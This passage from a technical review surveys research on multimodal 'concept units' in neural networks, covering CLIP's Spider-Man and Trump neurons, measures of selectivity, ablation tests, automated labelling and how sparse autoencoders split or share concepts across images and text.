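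Some units in the shared layers came to detect the same kind of object in all three modalities. Aytar and colleagues illustrate this with the inputs that most activated selected units, so it is unclear how common such units were. The network could also match sentences with sounds, although it had never received the two together. Given a sentence, it ranked the correct sound at a median position of 135, compared with 500 by chance. Units can therefore respond across modalities without competing with each other, at least for broad kinds of object. Whether competition helps with individual people remains untested.

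Sparse coding alone is not sufficient either. Kaushik and colleagues applied SAEs to a network that already represents music and its written descriptions in a common form. With an ordinary SAE, the code for a piece of music was most similar to the code for the name of its genre in 37.6% of cases. Adding the penalty that favours shared units raised this to 70.5%, close to the original network's 71.0%. The ordinary SAE encodes the music and the text separately, so using the same unit for both does not make either code sparser. In Kim and colleagues' network, the face and the name are parts of one input, so a shared unit does make the code sparser.

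## Searching a trained network for concept units and scoring them

Kim and colleagues built their network so that faces and names would share units. Units that respond to a person in both pictures and words also appeared in CLIP, a network OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their captions (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*).

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to produce similar outputs for an image and its own caption and dissimilar outputs for mismatched pairs. Goh and colleagues studied only the image encoder, so when a unit "responds to a word", the input is a picture of the word, like the printed names given to Kim and colleagues' network.

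### How the CLIP units were found

Goh and colleagues focused on RN50-x4, a medium-sized version of CLIP with about 2,560 units in its last convolutional layer. They first ran a large collection of images through the network and looked at the ones that activated each unit most, known as dataset examples. Two of them found the best-known unit, for Spider-Man, this way.

Goh and colleagues also synthesized images by starting from an arbitrary image and repeatedly changing its pixels to raise a unit's activation. The result can show something that is missing from the image collection. But if a unit responds to several kinds of picture, the result is often a jumble or shows only one of them, so they added a term that steers the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces, logos or text.

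To search with text, they turned English words into pictures and recorded which words activated each unit most. They also started from a given unit and changed a caption step by step until the text side matched that unit as well as possible. For a unit that responds to shocked faces, one resulting caption began with "omg!".

The Spider-Man unit is number 244 in the second-to-last layer of RN50-x4. It responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of him, and to the printed word "spider". It also responds to real spiders and to other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics, so it represents a theme more than a single character. Goh and colleagues give only examples as evidence of the unit's selectivity, with no hit rate or precision.

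Goh and colleagues examined a unit for Donald Trump more closely. They divided its range of activations into equal intervals, collected about 650 images across them, and sorted the images into categories by hand without seeing the activations. Of the images that activated the unit by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to Trump. We can't tell from this sample how many pictures of Trump fail to activate the unit, because most images have activations near zero and the few misses would be lost among them. To help address this, they searched the web for photographs of 11 people giving speeches. The unit responded most to Trump and more weakly to his associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

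Such units are common in CLIP, at least by the researchers' own judgement. The researchers considered 38 of 50 randomly sampled units interpretable. Another nine responded to several unrelated things, and the researchers could not interpret the other three.

### CLIP had no sparse coding

CLIP's training includes no sparsity penalty, no reconstruction of the input and no LCA-style inhibition, so units that respond to a person or theme in photographs, drawings and printed words can develop without sparse coding. Like Kim and colleagues' network, CLIP was trained on images together with text. The task of matching images with text does not seem essential either, because Goh and colleagues found similar units in an earlier version that learned to generate text word by word.

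Feucht points out in *Neuron Interpretation* (2024), a course page written with Bau, that CLIP must extract high-level meaning from images to succeed at its task. It is more surprising that some of these meanings end up in single units, since a combination of many units could carry the same information.

CLIP represents most concepts with combinations of units. Goh and colleagues report that the vast majority of people CLIP recognises have no unit of their own, and Trump was the only person with a unit in every version they examined. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the researchers could not find a San Francisco unit. Sparse coding might still produce more concept units or more selective ones. Testing this would require training two otherwise identical networks on the same data, one with sparse coding and one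 without.

CLIP's activations cluster around zero, and strong ones are rare, even though its training objective does not explicitly encourage sparsity. CLIP is therefore also not evidence that sparse activity is unimportant.

### From candidate to concept unit

A striking set of top images is a reason to test a unit further. A full test has five stages:

1. Search for candidates, using the strongest dataset examples, synthesized images or words. With thousands of units to choose from, some will look selective by chance.
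2. Measure selectivity on new images, including many without the concept. Reusing the images from the search would make the score too high.
3. Measure invariance by calculating the hit rate separately for different views, for drawings and for names, with each input presented alone. A single average could conceal that the unit ignores names.
4. Try similar concepts. For a Halle Berry unit, these would include other actresses with short hair, other women dressed as Catwoman, and names with similar spelling.
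5. Intervene. Switch the unit off or raise its activation, and check whether the network's output changes more for this concept than for others.

There is some evidence for the Trump unit at each of the first four stages. For the Spider-Man unit, there are examples of different kinds of picture, but no measurements on a separate test set.

### Four ways to describe selectivity

The ROC area, which Quian Quiroga and colleagues used for human neurons, is the probability that a random image of the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. Precision is the share of images showing the concept among those that activate the unit above a chosen threshold.

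Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, use a class selectivity index, which compares average activations:

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

Here μ<sub>max</sub> is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ<sub>−max</sub> is its average for all other classes. The index is 0 if the averages are equal and 1 if only one class activates the unit.

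The activity-triggered average is the average of all inputs, weighted by the unit's activation. It gives a picture instead of a score. Kim and colleagues' pictures, for example, show a blurred face and name.

These measures can differ widely for the same unit. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for 90% of the images that show a concept and for 2% of other images, and 0 otherwise. In a collection of 100,000 images, 100 of which show the concept, the unit responds to 90 of those 100 and to 1,998 of the other 99,900. Its precision is 90 divided by 2,088, or about 4%.

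| Measure | Concept in half of the images | Concept in one image in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Class selectivity index | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Precision | 98% | 4% |
| Correlation between activation and concept | 0.88 | 0.19 |

The ROC area and the selectivity index are the same in both columns because neither depends on how common the concept is. The invariant human units in the 2005 study also had a median area of 0.94. To reach a precision of 50% for the rare concept, the unit would have to respond to no more than about 0.09% of other images. A small test cannot establish a rate this low. With 100 other images, even the unit that responds to 2% of them would produce no false positives in about 13% of tests.

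Precision depends on how common the concept is, and it does not count misses. A unit that responds only to one photograph of Halle Berry has perfect precision, even though it misses every other photograph of her.

The selectivity index would also be 1 for that unit, and it can hide a second preference. If a unit responds equally to two of 1,000 classes and to nothing else, the second class is averaged with the 998 that get no response, and the index is 0.998. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge the opposite problem, that a unit carrying a little information about every class gets a low score.

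The activity-triggered average does not show misses and false positives separately. In the example with the rare concept, 96% of the average's weight would come from images without the concept. If those images have little in common, they blur into a background and the concept may still be visible, which makes the unit look more selective than it is. A unit that responds to two people would produce a blend of their faces.

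### When the measures disagree

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared such measures on AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. They examined 5,210 units in AlexNet's last three hidden layers, using the 721,536 images that the network classified correctly. They calculated precision from the 60 images that activated each unit most.

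In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of 2,239 units had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Gale and colleagues also applied a stricter measure, the share of a class's images that activate a unit more strongly than any image from another class does. The best unit in the network scored 8%.

One unit seemed to detect Monarch butterflies. Monarchs appeared in 59 of the 60 images that activated it most strongly, and its selectivity index was 0.92. Earlier researchers called a unit an object detector if its precision was above 0.75, so this one would easily qualify. But those 59 images were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images, and 72 Monarch images did not activate the unit at all.

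A lower threshold detects more Monarch butterflies but also produces more false positives. Gale and colleagues chose the threshold with the largest difference between the hit rate and the false positive rate, which was 0.82. They report that more than 99% of the images that activated the unit above this threshold were not Monarchs. Their other figures imply at most 98.7%, but the unit is a poor detector at this threshold either way.

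This threshold is as one-sided as the top 60 images because it gives the two rates equal weight, although there were about 580 times as many other images as Monarchs. It therefore accepts a huge number of false positives to detect a few more Monarchs. Plotting precision against the hit rate for every threshold is more informative, and the area under this curve summarises the trade-off in one number. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses a closely related score, average precision, to pick out concept-selective units in language models.

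Synthesized images did not conclusively show what AlexNet's units represent. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers 100 synthesized images for each unit and asked whether the images had an object in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59.3% of output units, but for fewer than 5% of units in the two hidden layers tested. For one hidden unit, the volunteers saw dogs in the images and the photograph that activated the unit most was of a retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

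Gale and colleagues found similarly low selectivity in a few "bus" units from two newer image classifiers. They did not test CLIP, whose training on captions might produce more selective units, but their results are a reason not to judge the Spider-Man unit by its top images.

A score should also drop when researchers give a unit the wrong label. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores in this way. They started with a label that fitted a unit, then made it too narrow by removing it from a random half of its images, or too broad by adding it to an equal number of random images. Only five scores reliably fell in both cases:

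- correlation
- cosine similarity
- the area under the curve of precision against hit rate
- the F1-score, which combines precision and hit rate
- intersection over union, which divides the number of images that both activate the unit and show the concept by the number that do either

The ROC area failed. In the example with 100 concept images, removing the label from 50 of them leaves the area at 0.94, because those 50 make almost no difference among 99,900 others. The score therefore could not tell a unit for Halle Berry from one for Halle Berry with short hair. Precision falls by half in this test but fails the other one. A unit that responds only to dogs has perfect precision for "dog" and also for "animal". (Oikarinen and colleagues call this measure "recall", because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.)

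Rare concepts caused most of the failures. When a concept appeared in more than 10% of the inputs, nearly all the scores could detect a label that was too broad. This matters for units that represent individual people, who appear in very few images.

### Switching units off and turning them up

A unit with excellent scores may still have no effect on the network's output. Researchers test for an effect with ablation, in which they set the unit's activation to zero and measure how the output changes.

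Morcos and colleagues measured how a unit's selectivity correlated with the damage from removing it in three image classifiers. The correlation was only 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in a network for small photographs, so the more selective units tended to matter less. They conclude that selective units may not be necessary for good performance.

Their test is poorly suited to concept units, though, because it measures damage across all classes. If a network sorts images into 1,000 equally common classes and a unit matters for only one, removing it can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Feucht and Bau describe an earlier experiment in which removing a single "snow" unit from a scene-recognition network lowered its accuracy for one class, ski resorts, by 9% to 10%.

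Ablation can also miss a unit's role if other units carry the same information, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They instead trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results show that networks do not need to learn selective units, and that such units sometimes make the networks worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important during the first passes through the training data. These experiments tested object classes in image classifiers, so they do not show whether CLIP needs its units for people.

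Researchers can also test a unit by raising its activation. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP a blank image and raised the activation of the unit most closely linked to an emotion word, which increased CLIP's score for the match between the image and that word. This is direct evidence that a single unit can influence CLIP's output, but it doesn't show how much the unit contributes when CLIP processes a real photograph.

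In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) tested units in a system that writes image captions. The system consists of an image network trained without text, the language model GPT-J, trained without images, and a single layer that converts the image network's output into input for GPT-J. Only this layer was trained on images with captions.

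For each image, the researchers looked for GPT-J units that contributed to the first noun in the caption. To measure a unit's contribution, they multiplied its activation by how much a small increase in that activation would raise the noun's score. They also worked out which words each unit makes more likely. One unit was active on the parts of images that showed horses, and it made words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies" more likely. For 12 kinds of object, they compared the areas that activated the chosen units with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. These areas matched the outlines better than the areas that activated random units from the same layers.

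Switching off up to 6,400 of the highest-scoring units lowered the probability of the noun by 80% on average, while switching off the same number of random units had little effect. Concepts also disappeared from the captions. The 6,400 units are about 1.4% of the units of this type in GPT-J, so the result shows that a small share of units matters, but it doesn't show that any single unit does. Some effect was likely anyway, because the researchers had chosen the units for their estimated influence on that noun. A stricter test would check whether other nouns in the same caption remain.

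The experiment also shows that a unit can become multimodal after learning from text alone, if another part of the system learns to translate images into a form that already activates it. In Kim and colleagues' network, a unit learned a face and a name together, but GPT-J's units learned only from text and stayed fixed when the researchers connected the image network.

### Automated labelling

Large models have too many units for people to inspect. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reviews programs that label them automatically. The earliest, Network Dissection, compares a unit's activations with concepts that people have marked in a set of images, so it can find only those concepts. Later programs use a language model to describe the images that activate the unit most. One, MAIA, can also generate or edit images to test proposed labels.

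In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label units in LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about images, based on the examples that activated each unit most strongly. To test each label, they had GPT-4o use it to predict which words would activate the unit, and Grounded SAM 2 predict which parts of an image would. For units that respond to both images and text, the average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.235. Labels based on random examples scored 0.175, so using the strongest examples helped only a little. The test inputs all came from each unit's 20 strongest examples, so these scores provide little evidence about false positives on ordinary images.

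Newer methods are meant to improve on this. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model and an image generator to refine its labels over several rounds. It may still describe only one thing a unit responds to, and it works only for concepts that both models have learned, which could be a problem for units that represent little-known people. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) examines whether labels improve when the labelling model also receives contrasting examples, which resembles the test with similar concepts. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether a single visual feature explains all of a unit's top images, and checks this approach with a separate prediction task.

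### Multimodal units in current models

LLaVA 1.5 has 352,256 units of the type that Xu and colleagues studied. From 23,000 images with descriptions, they took the 50 that activated each unit most and counted how often the unit responded strongly to the image, the text or both. By this measure, 5.4% of units were clearly visual, 14.2% clearly textual and 5.5% clearly multimodal. Multimodal units were more common in later layers. One responded to doughnuts in the image and to the word in the description.

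Xu and colleagues observed that multimodal units usually responded to the same concept in images and text, but their classification does not require the concepts to match. The image and its description were also part of the same input, and this kind of model can use earlier parts of the input when processing later ones. A unit's response to the word "doughnut" may therefore partly reflect the picture that came before it.

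In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested InstructBLIP, another model that answers questions about images. They asked about the same person or thing in two separate versions, one with a name but no image and one with an image but no name, and ranked the units by their contribution to each answer. The top 1,000 units for text and for images overlapped by only 0.022. Two random sets of that size from about 350,000 units would overlap by less than 0.003, so the overlap was above chance, but few of the top units were shared. When the model received both the image and the name, its top units were almost the same as for the image alone, with an overlap of about 0.93.

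Because of this separation, the model often still gave the old answer to a text-only question after researchers used existing methods to change a fact with an image and text together. However, Fu and colleagues measured each unit's contribution at the last position of the input, just before the model answers, so they could have missed shared units that recognise the person earlier.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, found more sharing between sound and text. They tested three models on 24 labels for animal sounds, emotions, speakers' gender and spoken languages. They presented recordings and written descriptions separately, and selected one set of units from each. For each label, they chose the units whose activation stood out most from their activation for other labels. The two sets overlapped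 more when their labels matched, as with a barking dog and a description of one, than when they did not. This held in all nine combinations of model and task that had enough labels for a statistical test.

The researchers then changed the shared units' activations while the model listened to something else, basing the change only on the difference between the activations for two written descriptions. In 42 of 72 cases, this made the model give the target answer significantly more often than changing random units did. One model reported "happy" for every silent recording, compared with 20% of them before the change and 45% with the best random set of units. In two of the three models, switching off the shared units for a task always impaired that task before the others. The third model showed weaker effects, possibly because it also received a written transcript of any speech.

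Lin and colleagues changed whole sets of units, so their results do not identify a single unit for "happy" or "dog". The contrast with Fu and colleagues may come from how the studies chose units, but Lin and colleagues also tested broad categories, while Fu and colleagues tested particular people and things. Models may share units between modalities for a category such as "dog" without doing so for an individual.

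## Recovering concepts shared by images and text with sparse autoencoders

A search through single units will miss a concept that a network represents with a combination of many units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can sometimes find such a concept by recoding the network's activations into a much larger set of units. But in models of images and text, an SAE often learns one unit for pictures of a thing and another for its name.

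### Why a network's own units mix concepts

Many units in trained networks respond to unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cellphones and rulers. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, and a unit with a single meaning monosemantic.

A common explanation is superposition. A layer of 1,000 units has only 1,000 independent directions, but the network may have to represent many more concepts than that. If only a few of them are present at any one time, it can give them overlapping directions with little confusion. For example, a layer of two units, which can also take negative values, could represent three concepts like this:

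| Concept | Network unit 1 | Network unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cup | −0.5 | −0.87 |

All three concepts affect unit 1, which has the same activation for a car and a cup. Each concept has its own direction but no unit of its own, and an SAE can learn one unit per direction.

### How an SAE recodes activations

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes the activations *a* of the SAE's units from the network's activations *x*, and the decoder reconstructs *x* from *a*:

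$$a=\max\big(W(x-b),\,0\big),\qquad \hat x=\Phi a+b$$

Each row of *W* determines what one SAE unit responds to. Φ is the dictionary, and *b* is a constant offset. Training leaves the original network unchanged and adjusts *W*, Φ and *b* to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$$

Apart from a factor of ½, this is the sparse coding objective. In the example, suppose that *W* and Φ both contain the three directions from the table and that *b* is zero. The dot products of a cat's vector with the three rows of *W* are then 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The encoder sets the negative values to zero, so only the cat unit is active.

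Many recent SAEs replace the penalty with a Top-K rule, which keeps the *K* largest activations and sets the rest to zero. If *K* is 2, activations of 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.9, 0, 0.7 and 0. Researchers can then choose the number of active units directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) point out in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* that the rule also avoids the penalty's side effect of shrinking every activation. To reduce the number of dead units, some Top-K SAEs add a loss term that trains never-active units to reconstruct the input.

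These codes can be very sparse. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) studied an SAE in which at most 256 of 131,072 units, or 0.2%, are active at once. In the joint layer of Kim and colleagues' network, the share was about 20%. The 0.2% limit comes from the choice of *K*, so it is not a finding about the network.

### What the single pass loses

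Unlike LCA, an SAE computes its code in one pass. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, study what this shortcut costs. The amortisation gap is the difference between the SAE's code and the best sparse code. (To amortise inference is to learn one formula in advance and reuse it for every input.)

O'Neill and colleagues prove that this gap cannot be zero if there are more concepts than dimensions and at least two can be present at once, even when an ideal method could recover the code. For instance, in the example with three concepts, a cat and a car together produce the network activations (0.5, 0.87). The dot product of these activations with the cat row and with the car row is only 0.5, so the SAE's reconstruction is half as strong as it should be. In LCA, the overlap of −0.5 between the two patterns makes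 their units excite each other, and both settle at the correct value of 1 if the threshold is near zero.

Different encoder weights would not solve the problem, because the encoder computes only one weighted sum for each of its units, and the correct sum for "cat" depends on what else is present. If *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are the activations of the two network units, the correct activation for "cat" is *x*<sub>1</sub> + 0.58*x*<sub>2</sub> when a car is also present, but *x*<sub>1</sub> − 0.58*x*<sub>2</sub> when a cup is.

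O'Neill and colleagues created artificial data by mixing 16 concepts into eight dimensions, with three concepts present at a time, and measured how well each method's recovered activations correlated with the true ones. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the SAE. When given the true dictionary, an encoder with an additional layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE, though both need only one pass. Much of the gap therefore comes from the simplicity of the SAE's encoder.

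They also compared an SAE, LCA, and an encoder with an additional layer on 768-dimensional activations from the language model GPT-2. Each method learned 16,896 units. They measured how easy the units were to interpret by having GPT-4o describe 500 random units per method, then having a second copy use the descriptions to predict which new examples would activate each unit.

| | SAE | Encoder with an additional layer | LCA |
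|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (normalised) | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Average number of active units | 36 | 31 | 19 |
| Dead units | 11% | 22% | 0% |
| Median F1-score of the descriptions | about 0.6 | 0.83 | about 0.6 |

The additional layer produced units that were much easier to describe, but LCA did no better than the SAE. This is a weak test of LCA, because O'Neill and colleagues ran it for only 100 steps and did not optimise it for this scale. None of its activations reached exactly zero, so the 19 units counted as active are those with activations above 0.00001. The experiment shows that a better encoder can improve the units of a real network, but it does not show that competition between units improves them.

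### Single-concept units in vision-language models

To test SAEs on images, Pach and colleagues trained them on activations from CLIP's image encoder. They scored each unit by how similar the images that activate it are:

$$\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m}$$

Here *a*<sub>n</sub> is the unit's activation for image *n*, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *s*<sub>nm</sub> is the similarity of images *n* and *m* according to another network, DINOv2. Suppose a unit responds fully to two parrots and a ruler, and to nothing else. If the parrots have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler, the unit scores 0.33. (Pach and colleagues print the formula with the number of pairs in the denominator, but the scores of up to 1.00 that they report require the total weight.)

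To check the score against human judgement, they showed people the top images of two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score in 79% of 1,000 questions. Agreement was 56%, barely above chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 94% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

The best of CLIP's own units scored 0.01 in every layer tested. In SAEs with the same number of units as the layer, the best unit scored between 0.57 and 0.86, and in SAEs 64 times as large it scored 1.00. The best score is a poor guide to the typical unit, because a larger SAE has more chances to produce a high one. More informatively, about 90% of the units in a same-size SAE scored higher than CLIP's own units in the last layer.

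Like precision, this score ignores misses, so a unit with a high score may still be a poor detector. Stricter sparsity raised the scores but made the reconstructions worse. The SAE explained 67% of the variance in CLIP's activations with 20 active units but only 31% with one.

Pach and colleagues then inserted an SAE into LLaVA 1.5, which uses CLIP's image encoder. They gave LLaVA a blank white image, asked for a short love poem, and raised the activation of a unit for pencils. As they raised it further, the poem mentioned more features of pencils, until it was only about pencils. When they set the units for knives and laptops to negative values, LLaVA left these objects out of its descriptions of photographs but still described the other objects correctly.

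The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 units, one at a time, and asked LLaVA to describe the white image in one word. The average similarity between the word and the unit's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, the average similarity between an image and its correct class name was 0.283. Single SAE units can therefore influence what a model writes, but the researchers set each activation to 100, so the test does not show how much the units contribute at their normal values.

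### Units that respond to both text and images

The pencil unit is part of an image encoder, so it can respond to a written name only if the name appears in a picture. In 2024, Anthropic applied SAEs to its language model Claude 3 Sonnet, which processes text and images. Some units responded to images of a person, place or thing and also to its name or description in many languages. One responded to images of the Golden Gate Bridge and to discussions of it in languages including Japanese, Chinese and Greek.

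The researchers had trained these SAEs only on text, so the units' responses to images are good evidence that Claude represents pictures and names in similar directions. But training never required the SAEs to reconstruct images, so it did not favor separate units for pictures. Training on both images and text might have produced such units.

Lanza and colleagues counted multimodal units in an SAE for LLaVA-NeXT, another model that answers questions about images. For each of the first 5,000 units, they had a larger model write one description of what the unit's most activating images had in common and another of what its most activating texts had in common. They counted a unit as multimodal if the two descriptions were similar enough according to both CLIP and another model, ALIGN. They classified 2,291 units as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal.

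The last figure depends heavily on the similarity threshold, which was set at 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 would have let 223 units pass, and one of 0.9 only 23. The larger model also received the accompanying question and answer with each image, and the image with each text, which could have made the descriptions more alike. Even so, fewer than 3% of the units passed at 0.8.

### Why one concept can get two units

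The final outputs of CLIP's two encoders are called embeddings. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces*, by Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), reports that in SAEs trained on the embeddings of four vision-language models, most units activated mainly for one modality, either images or text. A modality split occurs when the same concept activates different units for images and text.

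Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, explain the split with a simple model of an image embedding *x* and the embedding *y* of its caption:

$$x=\Phi z,\qquad y=\Psi z$$

The image and the caption share the list *z*, which gives the strength of each concept. Φ contains each concept's direction in image embeddings, and Ψ its direction in text embeddings. Barari and Kim's linked dictionaries have the same form, with one code and two dictionaries. But an ordinary SAE has only one dictionary, so each unit has to use the same direction for both modalities.

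Lee and colleagues prove that giving each concept one unit for images and another for text minimises the reconstruction error, provided that each concept is rarely present and the SAE has at least twice as many units as there are concepts. A single shared unit has to use a direction halfway between the concept's image and text directions. If the overlap between those two directions is ρ, the shared unit misses (1 − ρ)/2 of each one's squared length, while separate units reproduce both exactly.

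Making the SAE smaller does not reliably solve the problem. With too few units, some directions have to share a unit, but the SAE tends to merge the closest directions, and these may belong to different concepts.

To measure how much the directions differ, Lee and colleagues trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings. For each of 65 kinds of object, they chose the image unit that best separated pictures with the object from pictures without it, and the text unit that did the same for captions. The cosine distance between the two units' patterns, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.511. At that distance, the best shared unit would miss about 26% of each direction's squared length.

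Part of the distance could come from random differences in training, because even two SAEs trained on the same embeddings do not learn identical patterns. Lee and colleagues therefore compared units with strongly correlated activations from separate training runs. The mean distance was about 0.17 between two image SAEs and between two text SAEs, but 0.56 between an image SAE and a text SAE. The image-text distance fell to about 0.27 for the units that were most consistent across training runs. The difference between modalities seems real, but the 0.511 figure may overstate it.

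Whether an SAE learns shared units also depends on whether it receives the image and text together. In Kim and colleagues' network, the face and the name were parts of one input, and the joint pattern had a separate part for each, so sharing a unit made the code sparser even though they looked nothing alike. An SAE for CLIP usually encodes an image and its caption one at a time, like the SAE for music and text, so sharing a unit doesn't make the code sparser, and it increases the error whenever the image and text directions differ.

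The same problem can occur within a single image. Many vision models divide an image into small patches, and an SAE encodes each patch separately. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) show in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that shuffling the patches does not change the value of the usual objective. The objective therefore does not favor using one unit for all the patches of an object, and several units may each cover part of it.

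A modified training method splits each patch's code into two parts, one that should resemble the codes of neighbouring patches and one for local details. On artificial data, this method recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. On activations from DINOv2, the units matched concepts and image regions better, but the reconstructions lost fine detail.

### Matching separate SAEs after training

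Lee and colleagues address this by training a separate SAE for each modality and then matching the units of the two SAEs. They run many images and captions through the SAEs, calculate how strongly each image unit's activation correlates with each text unit's, and choose the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. They then renumber the text units so that matched units have the same number. As in linked dictionaries, each pair has a separate pattern for each modality, but the units are linked only after training.

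They tested this on CLIP embeddings, training on 2.8 million captioned images. The main test used only the codes to find the caption for an image, or the image for a caption. Another used the codes to match ImageNet photographs to their class names. The table also includes two methods that train a single SAE so that images and text share units. One is Kaushik and colleagues' group-sparse penalty, and the other is the Iso-Energy loss, which is lower when an image and its caption activate the same units.

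| Method | Reconstruction error | Correct caption ranked first | Correct image ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared SAE with Iso-Energy loss | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared SAE with group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, not matched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

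Matching more than doubled the share of correct captions and images. It did not increase the reconstruction error, because it only changes how the units are numbered. Its advantage over the group-sparse penalty depends on the settings. With 64 active units instead of 32, the group-sparse penalty ranked the correct caption first slightly more often than matching did (11.8% against 11.2%), although its reconstruction error was much higher.

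Retrieval uses the whole code, so it does not directly test for concept units. Lee and colleagues also counted the objects whose best image unit and best text unit had the same index. Of 65 objects, 29 met this test with matched SAEs, 18 with the Iso-Energy loss, 16 with an ordinary shared SAE and five with the group-sparse penalty. The group-sparse penalty had given the best retrieval of the shared SAEs, so better retrieval does not guarantee more concept units. Even the best method failed for more than half of the objects, and the objects tested were common categories, not individual people.

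In a single training run, one-to-one matching of image units to text units ranked the correct caption first for 18.7% of images. Procrustes alignment, which rotates one code to fit the other, did so for 25.5%. But rotation mixes the units, so an image unit no longer corresponds to one text unit.

Lee and colleagues also used the matched units to change image embeddings. They found the text unit for an object, such as an elephant, and added the matching image unit's pattern to the embeddings of pictures without that object. A search with the changed embeddings ranked pictures of the object higher than it did with the other methods. This is evidence that some matched pairs share a meaning, because they chose the text unit from captions and tested its partner on images.

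### Rewarding shared units during training

The methods that encourage sharing during training have to overcome the extra reconstruction error. Kaushik and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, for every split dictionary there is a non-split one that aligns the modalities better. This result does not guarantee that the non-split dictionary reconstructs the embeddings equally well or that training will find it.

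Lee and colleagues calculate how the group-sparse penalty affects a single concept. Suppose the concept has strength 1 whenever it is present, and its image and text directions are 0.511 apart. By their formulas, the best solution has separate units for images and text if the penalty's weight is below about 0.66, one shared unit with a compromise pattern if the weight is between 0.66 and 1.22, and no active units if it is above 1.22. These thresholds depend on the distance between the two directions, so no single weight is ideal for all concepts.

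Separate decoders for images and text can avoid the compromise pattern. *SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses one sparse encoder for both but reconstructs each from its own dictionary. Its training also rewards a unit for having correlated activations for images and their captions, which encourages sharing more directly than reconstruction does. VL-SAE, an earlier method that the paper cites, also studies concepts in a shared sparse space.

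Shen and colleagues used the method to connect DINOv2 to the language model Vicuna, which had been trained separately. Their system correctly answered about 83% of questions about whether an object was in an image, compared with 74% for the best of the other connection methods. The complete system also gives the language model other visual information, so these scores do not measure how much the shared units contributed.

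Liao and colleagues tried to improve shared units by changing only how the SAE represents images. They trained one SAE on both image patches and words in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes the two together. They grouped nearby patches that the model's attention linked strongly, then added a penalty that encouraged each unit to cover a whole group and different units to specialise in different groups.

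In one layer, the average overlap between image regions and their best-matching units rose from 0.516 to 0.594, and the SAE still explained more than 99% of the variance. In another layer, the share of units with consistent descriptions for images and text rose by 4.3%. Clearer visual units therefore seem to slightly improve sharing between images and text. Unlike the group-sparse penalty in CLIP, this method barely affected reconstruction, but it does not force an image and a word to use the same unit. The two methods were also tested on different models with different measures, so the results do not show which is better.

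### Differences between training runs and simple baselines

Papadimitriou and colleagues found that the dictionary an SAE learned depended on its random initial weights and on the mix of training data. However, the units with the most energy recurred consistently and accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction.

This is reassuring for common concepts but less so for units like the Halle Berry neuron. A unit for one person is rarely active and contributes little to the total reconstruction, so it is more likely to change between training runs. Researchers should check that such a unit reappears in several runs before treating it as part of how the network represents that person.

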